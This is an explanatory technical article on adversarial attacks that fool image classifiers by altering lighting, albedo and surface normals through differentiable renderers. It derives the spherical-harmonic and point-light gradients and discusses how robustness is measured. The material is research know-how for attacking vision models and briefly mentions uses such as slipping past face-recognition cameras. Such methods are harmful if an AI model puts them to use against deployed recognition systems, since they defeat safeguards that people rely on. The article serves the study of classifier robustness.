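# Adversarial lighting and reflectance: fooling image classifiers through a differentiable renderer

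## How light, surface and material make an image, and how a classifier is attacked through them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still give the original answer. Most research on such inputs alters pixels directly, but a smaller body of work alters the scene in the picture by changing the light that falls on an object, the directions its surface faces, or the way its material reflects light. The attacker builds the scene on a computer, renders it, runs the classifier on the resulting picture, and adjusts the light or the material until the label changes.

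In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) rendered a T-shirt that a standard network labelled correctly with 86% confidence. When they changed only the lighting, the network's top label became "miniskirt", at 28%, with "T-shirt" second at 21%. Understanding the attack requires a little optics and one use of the chain rule.

### From light to pixel

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene: shapes, materials, lights and a camera. For each pixel it finds the patch of surface that lies behind that pixel and works out how much light leaves the patch towards the camera. Renderers of very different kinds all approximate one formula, which Kajiya (1986), in *The Rendering Equation*, put forward as a common framework for the methods of the time. In today's usual notation it is

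$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega(n)} f_r(p,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

- $p$ is a point on a surface, and $\omega_o$ is the direction from it to the camera.
- $L_o$ is the light that leaves $p$ in that direction (strictly its radiance, the power per unit of area and of solid angle). The pixel records this.
- $L_e$ is light that the point gives off itself. It is zero unless the point belongs to a lamp, and it drops out from here on.
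- $\Omega(n)$ is the hemisphere of directions above the surface. The integral adds up the contributions from all of them, and $\omega_i$ stands for any one.
- $L_i$ is the light that arrives at $p$ from direction $\omega_i$.
- $n$ is the surface normal, an arrow of length one that points the way the surface faces. The product $\omega_i\cdot n$ is the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the incoming light.
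- $f_r$ describes the material.

The cosine accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area. Light arriving at 60 degrees from the normal delivers half as much energy per square centimetre as the same light from straight above. Tilting the patch therefore changes the pixel's value, even if the lamp and the material stay the same.

The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point left some other point, so the unknown appears on both sides. Kajiya expanded the solution into a series: light straight from the source, light scattered once, light scattered twice, and so on. Liu and colleagues include only a single bounce, from lamp to surface to camera, which makes the calculation fast but ignores shadows and the light that objects reflect onto one another.

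The material term $f_r$ is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, or BRDF. *4.3 Surface Reflection*, a section of the standard graphics textbook Physically Based Rendering, defines it as the radiance leaving in one direction divided by the light energy reaching the surface from one incoming direction. Each direction takes two angles, so at every point the BRDF is a function of four numbers. In the textbook's examples, a lemon looks much the same yellow from everywhere, apart from a whitish highlight, while what appears at a given spot on a mirror depends almost entirely on where the viewer stands. A surface with a physically possible BRDF never reflects more energy than it receives, which limits how an attacker can change a material while keeping it physically possible.

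A Lambertian surface is an idealised matte surface that looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Its BRDF is a constant, $\rho/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the albedo, the share of incoming light that the surface reflects, between 0 and 1. With one value each for red, green and blue, the albedo is what people perceive as the surface's colour. Dividing by $\pi$ makes the total share reflected exactly $\rho$, because the cosine adds up to $\pi$ over the hemisphere (Physically Based Rendering, *9.2 Diffuse Reflection*). Liu and colleagues write the BRDF as plain $\rho$, which only rescales the brightness. Paper and matte paint are fairly close to Lambertian, but less so when light hits them at a grazing angle.

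The light needs a description too. An environment map records how much light arrives from each direction, on the assumption that all of it comes from far away, as it does from the sky or from distant hills. Every point of the object then receives the same incoming light $L(\omega)$, and for a matte surface the equation shrinks to

$$L_o(p) = \frac{\rho(p)}{\pi}\int_{\Omega(n)} L(\omega)\,(\omega\cdot n)\,d\omega$$

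A point light has a position but no size. It shines equally in all directions, its light weakens with the square of the distance, and it casts shadows with hard edges, as Physically Based Rendering's *12.2 Point Lights* describes. Because its light reaches each point on a surface from only one direction, the integral reduces to a single term, $\frac{\rho}{\pi}\cdot\frac{J}{d^2}\cos\theta$, where $J$ is the light's intensity, $d$ its distance and $\theta$ the angle between the direction to the light and the surface normal.

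More realistic renderers add to these ingredients. *R-PGA* (2026), a paper on camouflage for physical attacks, gives each small element of a scene its own albedo, normal, roughness and degree of metallic shine. It lights them with an environment map plus a separate term for light that has already bounced.

In both matte formulas, a pixel's value is albedo times light, so a grey card in strong light and a white card in weak light can produce identical pixels. Almost any change to a picture's pixels can therefore be interpreted as repainting the surface, with one change of albedo per pixel, as *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out. Changes in lighting are more constrained, because turning up the light from the left brightens every patch that faces left, by amounts that depend on the object's shape and albedo.

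### Putting a renderer in front of the classifier

Liu and colleagues trace the study of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2014 made networks fail with noise too faint for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2015 with a fast way to compute such noise, and out of that work came the usual limit on the attacker, the pixel norm-ball. This is the set of images whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount under a chosen measure:

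$$\{\,I' : \|I'-I\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The $L^\infty$ norm measures a change to an image by the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, every pixel's brightness may change by up to 0.03.

Within the ball, the attacker searches for an image that makes the classifier fail, guided by the derivative of a cost function $C$ with respect to each pixel. Liu and colleagues build $C$ from cross-entropies. The cross-entropy of a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives it, so it grows as the label becomes less likely. Their $C$ is minus the cross-entropy of the correct label plus, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the cross-entropy of that label. Lowering $C$ makes the correct label less likely and the chosen wrong one more likely. Zeng and colleagues use a simpler cost function, the probability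 of the correct label.

Attacking the scene adds one link to this chain. Let $r$ be a renderer that turns scene parameters $X$ into an image, and $f$ a classifier that turns the image into label probabilities. The whole pipeline is $f(r(X))$, and the attacker can differentiate it with respect to $X$ and leave the pixels to follow. For a single scene parameter $u$, say the strength of the light from one direction, the chain rule gives

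$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u} = \sum_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial u}$$

with the sum running over all pixels $i$. The factor $\partial C/\partial I_i$ comes from the classifier, and it is the amount by which the cost would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. The factor $\partial I_i/\partial u$ comes from the renderer: how much brighter pixel $i$ would become if $u$ went up slightly. The attacker then moves $u$ a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, $u \leftarrow u-\gamma\,\partial C/\partial u$ with step size $\gamma$, renders the scene again and repeats. Liu and colleagues normally needed fewer than ten rounds, which took a few seconds.

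For a matte object under one distant lamp of strength $u$, pixel $i$ has the value $\frac{\rho_i}{\pi}u\cos\theta_i$, so its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\frac{\rho_i}{\pi}\cos\theta_i$. Pale patches that face the lamp respond strongly to a change in $u$, while black patches and patches turned away from the lamp do not respond at all. An attacker who controls individual pixels can brighten or darken each one as needed, but an attacker who controls only the lamp's strength has one number to adjust for the whole picture. The effect of adjusting it on the classifier is summed over all the pixels, so the helpful and harmful changes partly cancel.

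Zeng and colleagues limit how much the pixels can change, even when they attack the scene. In one set of experiments, they cut off any pixel change larger than 18 intensity levels. Liu and colleagues instead limit how much the lighting coefficients can change, and call this limit a parametric norm-ball.

### Three ways to differentiate a renderer

The classifier's factor is easy to compute, since training a network already relies on the same calculation. The renderer's factor is harder. In their survey *Differentiable Rendering*, Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) trace the difficulty to the step that selects a triangle for each pixel. Graphics programs usually store a shape as a mesh of triangles, and the renderer picks the one nearest the camera. That choice is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative, whereas the shading that follows is smooth.

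Radovanovic, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space*, make the same distinction for renderers that follow light through many bounces. Derivatives for materials and emitted light are efficient to compute, while changes in visibility require special techniques. This helps lighting and reflectance attacks, because brightening the sky or changing an albedo leaves every surface where it was. Moving a nearby lamp is harder to handle, because the hard edges of its shadows then move across pixels.

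The most direct way to get the derivative is to work out a formula by hand. Liu and colleagues do this for matte surfaces under distant light with a single bounce, and leave out gloss and shadow. They describe the light by a short list of coefficients of spherical harmonics (wave-like functions on the sphere), so the derivative with respect to each coefficient has a closed form. Their renderer handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory beyond 3,500.

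Software can also compute the derivatives. Automatic differentiation records the elementary operations in a rendering and applies the chain rule to them. It can handle far more complicated lighting, but Kato and colleagues noted that it used so much memory that it was limited to simple scenes. They also described a method by Nimier-David and colleagues that avoids storing the record by sending derivatives back along light rays. Radovanovic and colleagues use a method from the same family.

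Alternatively, a researcher can train a neural network to imitate a renderer, then differentiate the network. Zeng and colleagues ran half of their experiments through a rendering network, which takes surface normals, an environment map and material parameters as inputs. Liu and colleagues object that a learned renderer is biased towards the look of its training images, which makes its derivatives inaccurate. They add that Zeng's method took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example.

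Then there is trial and error, for renderers that nobody can differentiate. The attacker raises a parameter by a small amount $\delta$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the costs:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u}\approx\frac{C(u+\delta)-C(u-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

This estimates the whole product at once, classifier included. Zeng and colleagues used it with Blender, a free 3D graphics program that produced better images than their differentiable renderer and also let them move and rotate objects. It needs two renderings per parameter per step. Their object-classification scenes had 14 adjustable numbers, five of them for light, so a full gradient takes 28 renderings. To save time, a step may update only a random subset of the numbers. A full gradient for the 147 lighting coefficients that Liu and colleagues adjust would take 294 renderings.

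*UNDREAM* (2025) describes a long-standing divide between differentiable renderers, which handle only restricted scenes, and simulators such as the game engine Unreal, which include weather and movement but don't provide derivatives. It offers software to connect the two.

### What the attacker has, and what remains to settle

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute the classifier's factor exactly, while a black-box attacker has only the outputs. Trial changes work in both cases because they need only the probabilities. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which means switching on the second term in Liu and colleagues' objective function. An attack transfers if it still works when the model, the viewpoint or the medium changes. Transfer matters most to a black-box attacker, who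 can compute an attack on another network and try it on the target.

Very little of this research concerns light. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 24 papers on attacking networks using differentiable rendering. The attacks altered texture in fifteen of them, shape in seven, pose in five and illumination in two. The two papers on illumination are by Liu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues.

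The success rate of a lighting attack is the share of attacked inputs, all classified correctly beforehand, that the model gets wrong when only the lighting changes. This rate means little without a random baseline, which is the success rate of lighting drawn at random within the same limits, because a classifier might fail under any unusual light, even if no one chose that light to fool it.

An attack that works on rendered images may not work on photographs, because a derivative taken through a renderer applies only to that renderer. *UniTexture* (2026), a paper on object textures that mislead robot-control models, starts by fitting the renderer's light and material settings to the images that the robot's model receives, and warns that an attack may otherwise exploit rendering artifacts. Even with a well-fitted renderer, experiments are needed to find out whether a lamp in a real room affects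 a classifier in the same way as the rendered lamp.

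## How spherical-harmonic lighting is computed and differentiated

Liu and colleagues describe the light around an object with 49 numbers for each of red, green and blue, or 147 in total. Their renderer computes each pixel as a weighted sum of these numbers, which is easy to compute and differentiate. On a matte object, over a third of the 147 numbers have no effect, and 27 account for nearly all of the lighting's effect.

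### What the assumptions remove

Liu and colleagues start from the formula for a matte surface under an environment map, with a single bounce and no cast shadows. They rewrite it as an integral over all directions:

$$I = \rho\int_{S^2} u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot n,\,0)\,d\omega$$

Here $u(\omega)$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega$, $S^2$ is the whole sphere of directions, and the albedo $\rho$ appears without the usual division by $\pi$. The factor $\max(\omega\cdot n,0)$ is the clamped cosine, which equals the ordinary cosine for light from in front of the surface and zero for light from behind it. The clamp allows the integral to run over the same full sphere for every patch.

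The formula no longer depends on position, so two patches with the same albedo and normal are equally bright, even if one lies at the bottom of a cup and the other on a tabletop. The clamp still makes the far side of a ball dark, but the ball casts no shadow on the table.

The integral is still awkward because its value changes with every normal and $u$ could be any function on the sphere. Spherical harmonics solve both problems.

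### Expanding the light and the cosine

Spherical harmonics are smooth waves on a sphere, used much as sines and cosines are used for sounds. A weighted sum of them can reproduce any reasonable function on the sphere, and a few low-frequency ones capture its broad shape. The functions $Y_l^m$ are grouped into bands, where band $l$ holds the $2l+1$ functions of frequency $l$, numbered from $m=-l$ to $m=l$. Band 0 is a single constant, about 0.282. The three functions of band 1 are proportional to $x$, $y$ and $z$, so each is high on one side of the sphere and low on the other. One of the five functions in band 2 is proportional to $3z^2-1$, which is high at both poles and low around the equator.

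The functions are also orthonormal, which means that the product of two different ones integrates to 0 over the sphere and the square of any one integrates to 1.

The light becomes

$$u(\omega)\approx\sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}U_{l,m}\,Y_l^m(\omega),\qquad U_{l,m}=\int_{S^2}u(\omega)\,Y_l^m(\omega)\,d\omega$$

with one set of coefficients $U_{l,m}$ per colour. Seven bands have $1+3+5+7+9+11+13=49$ functions. Liu and colleagues start from the coefficients of a real lighting environment and let the attack change them.

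The clamped cosine gets the same treatment, but its coefficients depend on $n$, and computing them afresh for every normal would be tedious. The usual trick is to do it once, for a surface that faces straight up the $z$ axis. The clamped cosine is then symmetric about that axis, so every coefficient with $m\neq0$ vanishes and each band keeps just one number:

$$\tilde G_l = 2\pi\int_0^1 t\,Y_l^0(t)\,dt$$

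Here $t$ is the cosine of the angle between a direction and the $z$ axis, the only thing that $Y_l^0$ depends on. For band 0 the formula gives $2\pi\times\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi}\times\frac12=\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}$. For the higher bands Liu and colleagues take the closed formula from a 2003 paper by Basri and Jacobs. Turning the surface to face any other way needs no new integral, since the rotated coefficients are

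$$G_{l,m}(n)=\sqrt{\tfrac{4\pi}{2l+1}}\;\tilde G_l\,Y_l^m(n)$$

Now the renderer has to integrate one sum times another. Multiplied out, that is 49 × 49 products, but orthonormality removes every product of two different functions and turns the others into plain numbers. The integral collapses to

$$I=\rho\sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}A_l\,U_{l,m}\,Y_l^m(n),\qquad A_l=\sqrt{\tfrac{4\pi}{2l+1}}\;\tilde G_l$$

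A pixel's value is therefore the albedo times a sum of 49 terms. Each term is the product of a lighting coefficient, a harmonic evaluated at the surface normal, and a fixed band multiplier $A_l$.

| Band $l$ | Functions | Multiplier $A_l$ | As a number | Share of the squared clamped cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\pi$ | 3.142 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3 | $2\pi/3$ | 2.094 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5 | $\pi/4$ | 0.785 | 11.7% |
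| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | $-\pi/24$ | −0.131 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | $\pi/64$ | 0.049 | 0.1% |

The clamped cosine's coefficients are exactly zero in band 3 and every later odd band. The function equals $\frac12\cos\theta+\frac12|\cos\theta|$, where the first term lies entirely in band 1. The second term has the same value in opposite directions, so it contains only even bands.

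### Nine coefficients do nearly all the work

Bands 3 and 5 contain 18 of the 49 coefficients per colour, and an attacker can set these to any value without changing a single pixel of a matte object. Bands 4 and 6 contain another 22, whose multipliers are at most a twenty-fourth of band 0's. The remaining nine are in the first three bands.

Long before spherical-harmonic lighting was used to attack classifiers, *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* (Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, 2001) showed that nine coefficients are enough to compute the light reaching a matte surface with an average error of 1%. It also showed that this nine-coefficient approximation is a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of the surface normal. Activision's *ZH3 I3D Presentation Slides*, on lighting for video games, still treat four and nine coefficients per colour as the two sizes of most interest,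 though they call the larger one, with 27 numbers across three colours, "fairly heavy".

Basri and Jacobs describe the same fact geometrically, treating each picture of an object as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. As the light changes, the pictures of a convex matte object stay close to a flat nine-dimensional subspace. An attacker who changes the lighting in this model can move in at most 31 dimensions per colour channel, and in practice about nine, compared with tens of thousands of dimensions for an attacker who changes pixels freely.

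The last column of the table shows how quickly the bands' contributions shrink. *Accuracy of Spherical Harmonic Approximations for Images of Lambertian Objects* (Frolova, Simakov and Basri, 2004) calculates that, for a white ball under one distant lamp, band 0 alone gives 37.5% accuracy, two bands give 87.5% and three give 99.22%, measured by squared brightness. It also proves that the same figures hold on average for a convex matte object of any shape and colouring, as long as the lamp is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. The approximation is least accurate with a single lamp and improves as more lamps are added in random places.

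These are averages, and an attacker doesn't choose lights at random. Frolova and colleagues note that the low-order approximation can be arbitrarily bad for some lighting. A lamp almost directly behind the object would be such a case, because the visible side is nearly black and even a small error is large relative to it. But a classifier receives absolute brightness, and bands 4 and 6 contribute little to that unless their coefficients are very large.

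A matte surface smooths the light it reflects, which a mirror does not, so limiting the number of spherical-harmonic coefficients hardly changes how a matte object looks. Everything beyond band 6 makes up less than 0.1% of the squared clamped cosine, so a list of a million coefficients would give the attacker practically the same set of pictures. The limit therefore does little to keep an attack on a matte object plausible, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does so by filtering out rapidly varying light that doesn't occur in nature.

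How much the idle coefficients matter to an experiment depends on how the experimenter limits the attacker. When Liu and colleagues compare adversarial with random lighting, they let each coefficient change by at most 0.1, independently of the others. Under that rule, changing the 54 idle coefficients (18 in each colour) doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the limit applied to the total length of the change instead, random lighting would use much of it on idle coefficients, whereas a gradient attack would not change them. The attack would then beat the random baseline partly for a reason that has little to do with the classifier.

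### One attack step by hand

Because each coefficient appears in only one term, the derivative of pixel $i$ is simply what multiplies that coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial U_{l,m}}=\rho_i\,A_l\,Y_l^m(n_i)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $U$ because pixel values are linear in the lighting. The derivative is therefore the same under any lighting, and it predicts large changes as exactly as small ones until a pixel reaches the brightest value the image can store. For a fixed object and camera, a program can compute this derivative once and reuse it. The classifier isn't linear, so the program must recalculate the classifier's derivative in every round.

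Take a picture of two pixels in one colour. Both patches have albedo 0.6. The first faces along the $z$ axis, $n_1=(0,0,1)$, and the second faces sideways, $n_2=(1,0,0)$. The light has $U_{0,0}=1$ and $U_{1,0}=0.5$, with all other coefficients at zero, which is a soft glow from everywhere, stronger from the $+z$ side. The two harmonics involved are $Y_0^0=0.282$ and $Y_1^0=0.489\,n_z$. Including the band multipliers, the factors are $\pi\times0.282=0.886$ and $\frac{2\pi}{3}\times0.489=1.023$, so

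$$I_1=0.6\,(0.886\times1+1.023\times0.5)\approx0.84,\qquad I_2=0.6\,(0.886\times1+0)\approx0.53$$

The derivative with respect to $U_{0,0}$ is $0.6\times0.886=0.532$ for both pixels. The derivative with respect to $U_{1,0}$ is $0.6\times1.023=0.614$ for the first pixel and zero for the second, because light that varies along $z$ averages out for a patch that faces along $x$.

Suppose now that the classifier's factor $\partial C/\partial I$ is 0.4 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second. The attacker is trying to lower the cost $C$, so a darker first pixel would help, and so would a brighter second one. The chain rule gives

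$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial U_{0,0}}=0.4\times0.532-0.2\times0.532=0.106,\qquad\frac{\partial C}{\partial U_{1,0}}=0.4\times0.614=0.246$$

With a step size of 0.05 the new coefficients are

$$U_{0,0}=1-0.05\times0.106\approx0.995,\qquad U_{1,0}=0.5-0.05\times0.246\approx0.488$$

Rendering again gives about 0.828 and 0.529. Both pixels have become darker, which helps the attack at the first pixel but works against it at the second. An attacker altering pixels directly would have brightened the second. The lighting attacker could have done so too, by raising $U_{0,0}$ and cutting $U_{1,0}$ much more, but the direction of steepest descent for the whole cost function darkens both pixels. To first order, the cost function falls by a net 0.0036, after a rise of 0.0006 from the second pixel.

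A real attack uses the same sum, but with thousands of pixels and 147 coefficients. The background contributes nothing to the lighting derivative, because Liu and colleagues place the object in front of a plain colour or photograph that the rendered light does not reach. To find one light that fools the classifier from several camera positions, the attacker adds the gradients from each view, since all the views share the same coefficients.

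The update rule can produce physically impossible light, because a sum of spherical harmonics can be negative in some directions. With only the two coefficients of the example, the light is positive everywhere as long as $U_{1,0}$ is less than 0.577 times $U_{0,0}$. The starting point of 0.5 isn't far below that threshold. If the signs of the classifier's factors were reversed and stayed the same from round to round, the ninth step would cross it. Liu and colleagues' update formula has no term to prevent negative light. Their limit of 0.1 on each coefficient makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

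### Derivatives for albedo and surface normals

Repainting the object is even simpler to differentiate than relighting it. A pixel is albedo times the light sum, so its derivative with respect to albedo is the light sum, which is 1.398 for the first patch in the example and 0.886 for the second. If each patch has its own albedo, the same step size of 0.05 lowers the first from 0.6 to 0.572 and raises the second to 0.609. Both pixels now move the way the attacker wants, because the albedos can change independently, whereas the patches shared the same light. In Liu and colleagues' renderer, all the pixels in a mesh triangle share one albedo. They derive the formula for the albedo derivative, but their experiments attack lighting and shape.

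Normals enter through the harmonics:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial n}=\rho\sum_{l,m}A_l\,U_{l,m}\,\frac{\partial Y_l^m}{\partial n}$$

Since a normal has length one, only the part of this derivative perpendicular to the normal matters. In the example, the first patch faces the strongest light, so tilting it slightly doesn't change its brightness to first order. The second patch faces at right angles to the light, and its pixel brightens at a rate of 0.307 per radian as it tilts towards $+z$. A tilt of five degrees raises the pixel's value from 0.532 to 0.559. This patch doesn't respond to a change in $U_{1,0}$ but responds most to a tilt, so an attack on normals can change pixels that an attack on the light leaves unchanged.

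Liu and colleagues compute $\partial Y_l^m/\partial n$ using the two polar angles of the normal. Their formulas divide by $\sqrt{n_x^2+n_y^2}$, which is zero for a surface facing along the $z$ axis, as the first patch does. The brightness varies smoothly there, but the angles do not, just as longitude is undefined at the North Pole. Writing the harmonics as polynomials in $n_x$, $n_y$ and $n_z$, as Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan do for the first three bands, avoids the division.

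On a mesh, the chain rule needs one more step, because a triangle's normal depends on the positions of its corners. Lifting a corner by a small distance $\delta$ at right angles to the face turns the normal by $\delta/h$, where $h$ is the corner's distance from the opposite edge. An attacker can therefore change the shading of small triangles a lot with very little movement. Sliding a corner within the plane of the face doesn't turn the normal. Moving a corner can also hide or uncover what lies behind it, but Liu and colleagues ignore this effect on the grounds that an infinitesimal movement changes no pixel's visibility.

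### From 147 numbers to three: daylight

For an outdoor camera, the relevant lighting comes from the sky, but most settings of the 147 lighting coefficients don't look like any sky. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step that computes the coefficients from a few weather parameters, and the attacker may change only those parameters.

The sky comes from Preetham, Shirley and Smits (1999), in *A Practical Analytic Model for Daylight*. They simulated how air and haze scatter sunlight for twelve positions of the sun and five levels of haze, then fitted a compact formula to the results. Its inputs are the position of the sun, given by the angle $\theta_s$ from the point overhead and the compass angle $\phi_s$, and the turbidity $\tau$. Turbidity compares the whole atmosphere with clean air:

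$$\tau=\frac{t_m+t_h}{t_m}$$

where $t_m$ is the optical thickness of the air molecules (how much they scatter light on the way down) and $t_h$ that of the haze. Pure air has turbidity 1. At turbidity 6 the haze scatters five times as much as the molecules do. Liu and colleagues describe turbidity as cloudiness, which is a little misleading, because Preetham and colleagues cover clear and overcast skies but not partly cloudy ones. An attacker who turns this dial gets a hazier day, never a cloud passing in front of the sun.

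The conversion into harmonics is the work of Habel, Mustata and Wimmer (2008), in *Efficient Spherical Harmonics Lighting with the Preetham Skylight Model*. They noticed that each coefficient varies smoothly with the sun's height and the turbidity, and fitted a polynomial to it, of degree 13 in the angle and degree 7 in the turbidity:

$$\tilde U_{l,m}=\sum_{j=0}^{7}\tau^{\,j}\left(p_{0,j}+p_{1,j}\,\theta_s+\dots+p_{13,j}\,\theta_s^{13}\right)$$

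Each coefficient has its own table of 112 constants $p_{i,j}$. The compass angle needs no fitting, because changing it only rotates the sky about the vertical, and a rotation mixes the coefficients in pairs:

$$U_{l,m}=\tilde U_{l,m}\cos(m\phi_s)+\tilde U_{l,-m}\sin(m\phi_s)$$

Habel and colleagues use the opposite sign in front of the sine, which is equivalent to measuring the compass angle in the opposite direction. Either convention works if a program uses it consistently.

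Differentiating a polynomial and a rotation is school calculus. For the compass angle the result is

$$\frac{\partial U_{l,m}}{\partial\phi_s}=m\left(-\tilde U_{l,m}\sin(m\phi_s)+\tilde U_{l,-m}\cos(m\phi_s)\right)$$

and for the other two each power in the polynomial comes down by one. The attacker already has $\partial C/\partial U_{l,m}$ from the ordinary lighting attack, so the remaining step is a sum over all coefficients and colours, shown here for turbidity:

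$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial\tau}=\sum_{l,m}\frac{\partial C}{\partial U_{l,m}}\,\frac{\partial U_{l,m}}{\partial\tau}$$

The formula for $\phi_s$ gives the expected result for a surface facing straight up, such as a garden table. Only coefficients with $m=0$ light such a surface, and they do not depend on the compass angle, so the table is equally bright with the sun in the east or the south, provided the sun's height is the same.

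With three parameters instead of 147, an attacker has far less freedom, and Liu and colleagues report that adversarial skies exist but are harder to find. Negative light is also much less of a problem, because the weights can't vary freely. Preetham and colleagues warned that an earlier sky model, a series of waves with freely fitted weights, needed care to stay non-negative everywhere. Ripples still appear in the dark lower half of the sphere, because the sky stops abruptly at the horizon and a short series of waves overshoots there. Habel and colleagues damp these ripples by shrinking the $m=0$ coefficients of the higher bands.

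The polynomials are accurate only within the range they were fitted to. Habel and colleagues restrict turbidity to between 2.5 and 6, because a review by Zotti and others found that Preetham's sky is too bright at the horizon when turbidity is below 2.5. *An Analytic Model for Full Spectral Sky-Dome Radiance*, which presents a later sky model, lists sunsets and high turbidity as known weak points of Preetham's. Nothing in the optimisation steers an attack away from these conditions. If an attack ends at a very low sun or at the edge of the turbidity range, the error may come from the sky model as much as from the classifier, and the attack would be worth repeating with a better sky model.

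Liu and colleagues' daylight formulas also omit the sun's direct beam. The harmonics describe the sky, including the bright halo around the sun, and Habel and colleagues add direct sunlight as a separate light source. Without that source, the light that Liu and colleagues differentiate is closer to open shade than to full sunshine.

### How a nearby lamp differs

Everything so far depends on the light being far away. A desk lamp is not, and describing it takes different parameters. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, asks for a point light's position and its intensity, which makes four numbers, or six if each colour has its own intensity. Let $r$ be the arrow from a patch to the lamp and $d$ its length. Since the cosine at the surface is $(n\cdot r)/d$, the point-light formula becomes, for a patch that faces the lamp,

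$$I=\frac{\rho J}{\pi}\,\frac{n\cdot r}{d^3}$$

A pixel is proportional to the intensity $J$, so that derivative is just $I/J$. Position is more interesting. If $x$ is the location of the lamp, then

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}=\frac{\rho J}{\pi}\left(\frac{n}{d^3}-\frac{3\,(n\cdot r)\,r}{d^5}\right)$$

Unlike the derivative for a lighting coefficient, this one changes as the attack proceeds, so the renderer must compute it again after every step.

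If a lamp hangs two metres above a white table, lowering it by ten centimetres brightens the spot directly below by 11%. Moving it ten centimetres to the right instead hardly changes that spot, but it brightens a spot one metre to the right by 6% and darkens one a metre to the left by 6%. All three spots have the same normal and albedo, so under an environment map they would be equally bright whatever the attacker did. A nearby lamp can therefore produce brightness gradients across a flat surface that no choice of the 147 coefficients can.

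Frolova and colleagues worked out how far a lamp must be from a matte ball for the nine-coefficient approximation to work well. When the lamp is close, the odd bands no longer vanish, and band 3 matters. The approximation passes 99% accuracy once the gap between lamp and ball is about 13 times the ball's radius. With band 3 included, a gap of two radii is enough. For a ball with a radius of 8 centimetres, those gaps are roughly a metre and 16 centimetres.

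Frolova and colleagues' measurements on real objects fit the theory less closely. Using fifteen pictures each of a human face and a toy dinosaur, they found that nine coefficients captured 92.2% of the face with the lamp 20 centimetres away and 97.3% at 120 centimetres. Adding band 3 improved these figures by less than a third of a percentage point. Neither object was perfectly matte and both had some shadows, which probably explains most of the gap between theory and measurement.

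According to UCI Rendering's *PyTorch3D* page, light in that differentiable renderer doesn't weaken with distance unless the user modifies the source code. If an attacker lowers the table lamp straight down, the spot directly below it doesn't get brighter, and the gradient contains only the effect of the angle. Kato and colleagues describe a more realistic method, by Li and colleagues, that follows light through many bounces and differentiates with respect to camera, materials and shape, but it assumes that the scene contains no point lights.

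Other lights have more parameters. Physically Based Rendering describes a spotlight as a point light with a direction and two angles, one for the edge of the fully lit cone and one for where the light stops altogether. The same chapter describes a light that projects an image into the scene, like a slide projector. Each pixel of the image is a parameter of the light, so an attacker who controls the image regains much of the freedom that is lost when the light is distant and the object is matte.

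## The view that robustness should be measured in physical parameters

Liu and colleagues propose measuring a classifier's robustness by how often it fails under small changes to lighting or shape, rather than small changes to pixels. They built their renderer to support this proposal.

### The case against pixel limits

Apart from noise in the camera's sensor, almost everything that alters a photograph changes many pixels together. A cloud covering the sun, for example, changes thousands. A pixel norm-ball includes speckle that no scene could produce and, unless it is very large, excludes the change caused by the cloud. Liu and colleagues conclude that defences built against pixel attacks work only on unrealistic images. They make the same criticism of attacks that print an altered pattern onto a real object, because each spot of the pattern can still change independently of its neighbours.

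Photographs from vision science support the same point without involving a neural network. *Statistical characterization of real-world illumination* (Dror, Willsky and Adelson, 2004) shows four spheres of different materials, each photographed in two places. Compared pixel by pixel, images of different spheres in the same place are more alike than images of the same sphere in different places, yet people easily tell which sphere is which. A pixel limit loose enough to allow for the change of place would therefore also allow a change from one sphere to another, so images within the limit would not all have the same correct label.

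Liu and colleagues compare a pixel attack with attacks on lighting and shape, all with an $L^\infty$ norm of about 0.82 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The pixel attack ruins the picture, while the other two leave the object recognisable. The comparison is a little unfair, because a pixel attacker can change every pixel by 0.82, whereas a change of light may reach that figure in one corner of the object and alter the rest much less. But it does show that a picture can still look ordinary after a change with a large pixel norm.

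### What the security argument supports

Liu and colleagues support their claim that pixel limits have little to do with security by citing *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, also 2018). That paper sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. Some might need a change that nobody could notice. Others only have to preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A person trying to slip past a face-recognition camera only needs to look unsuspicious to the guards, a spammer only needs to get an advertisement across, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it.

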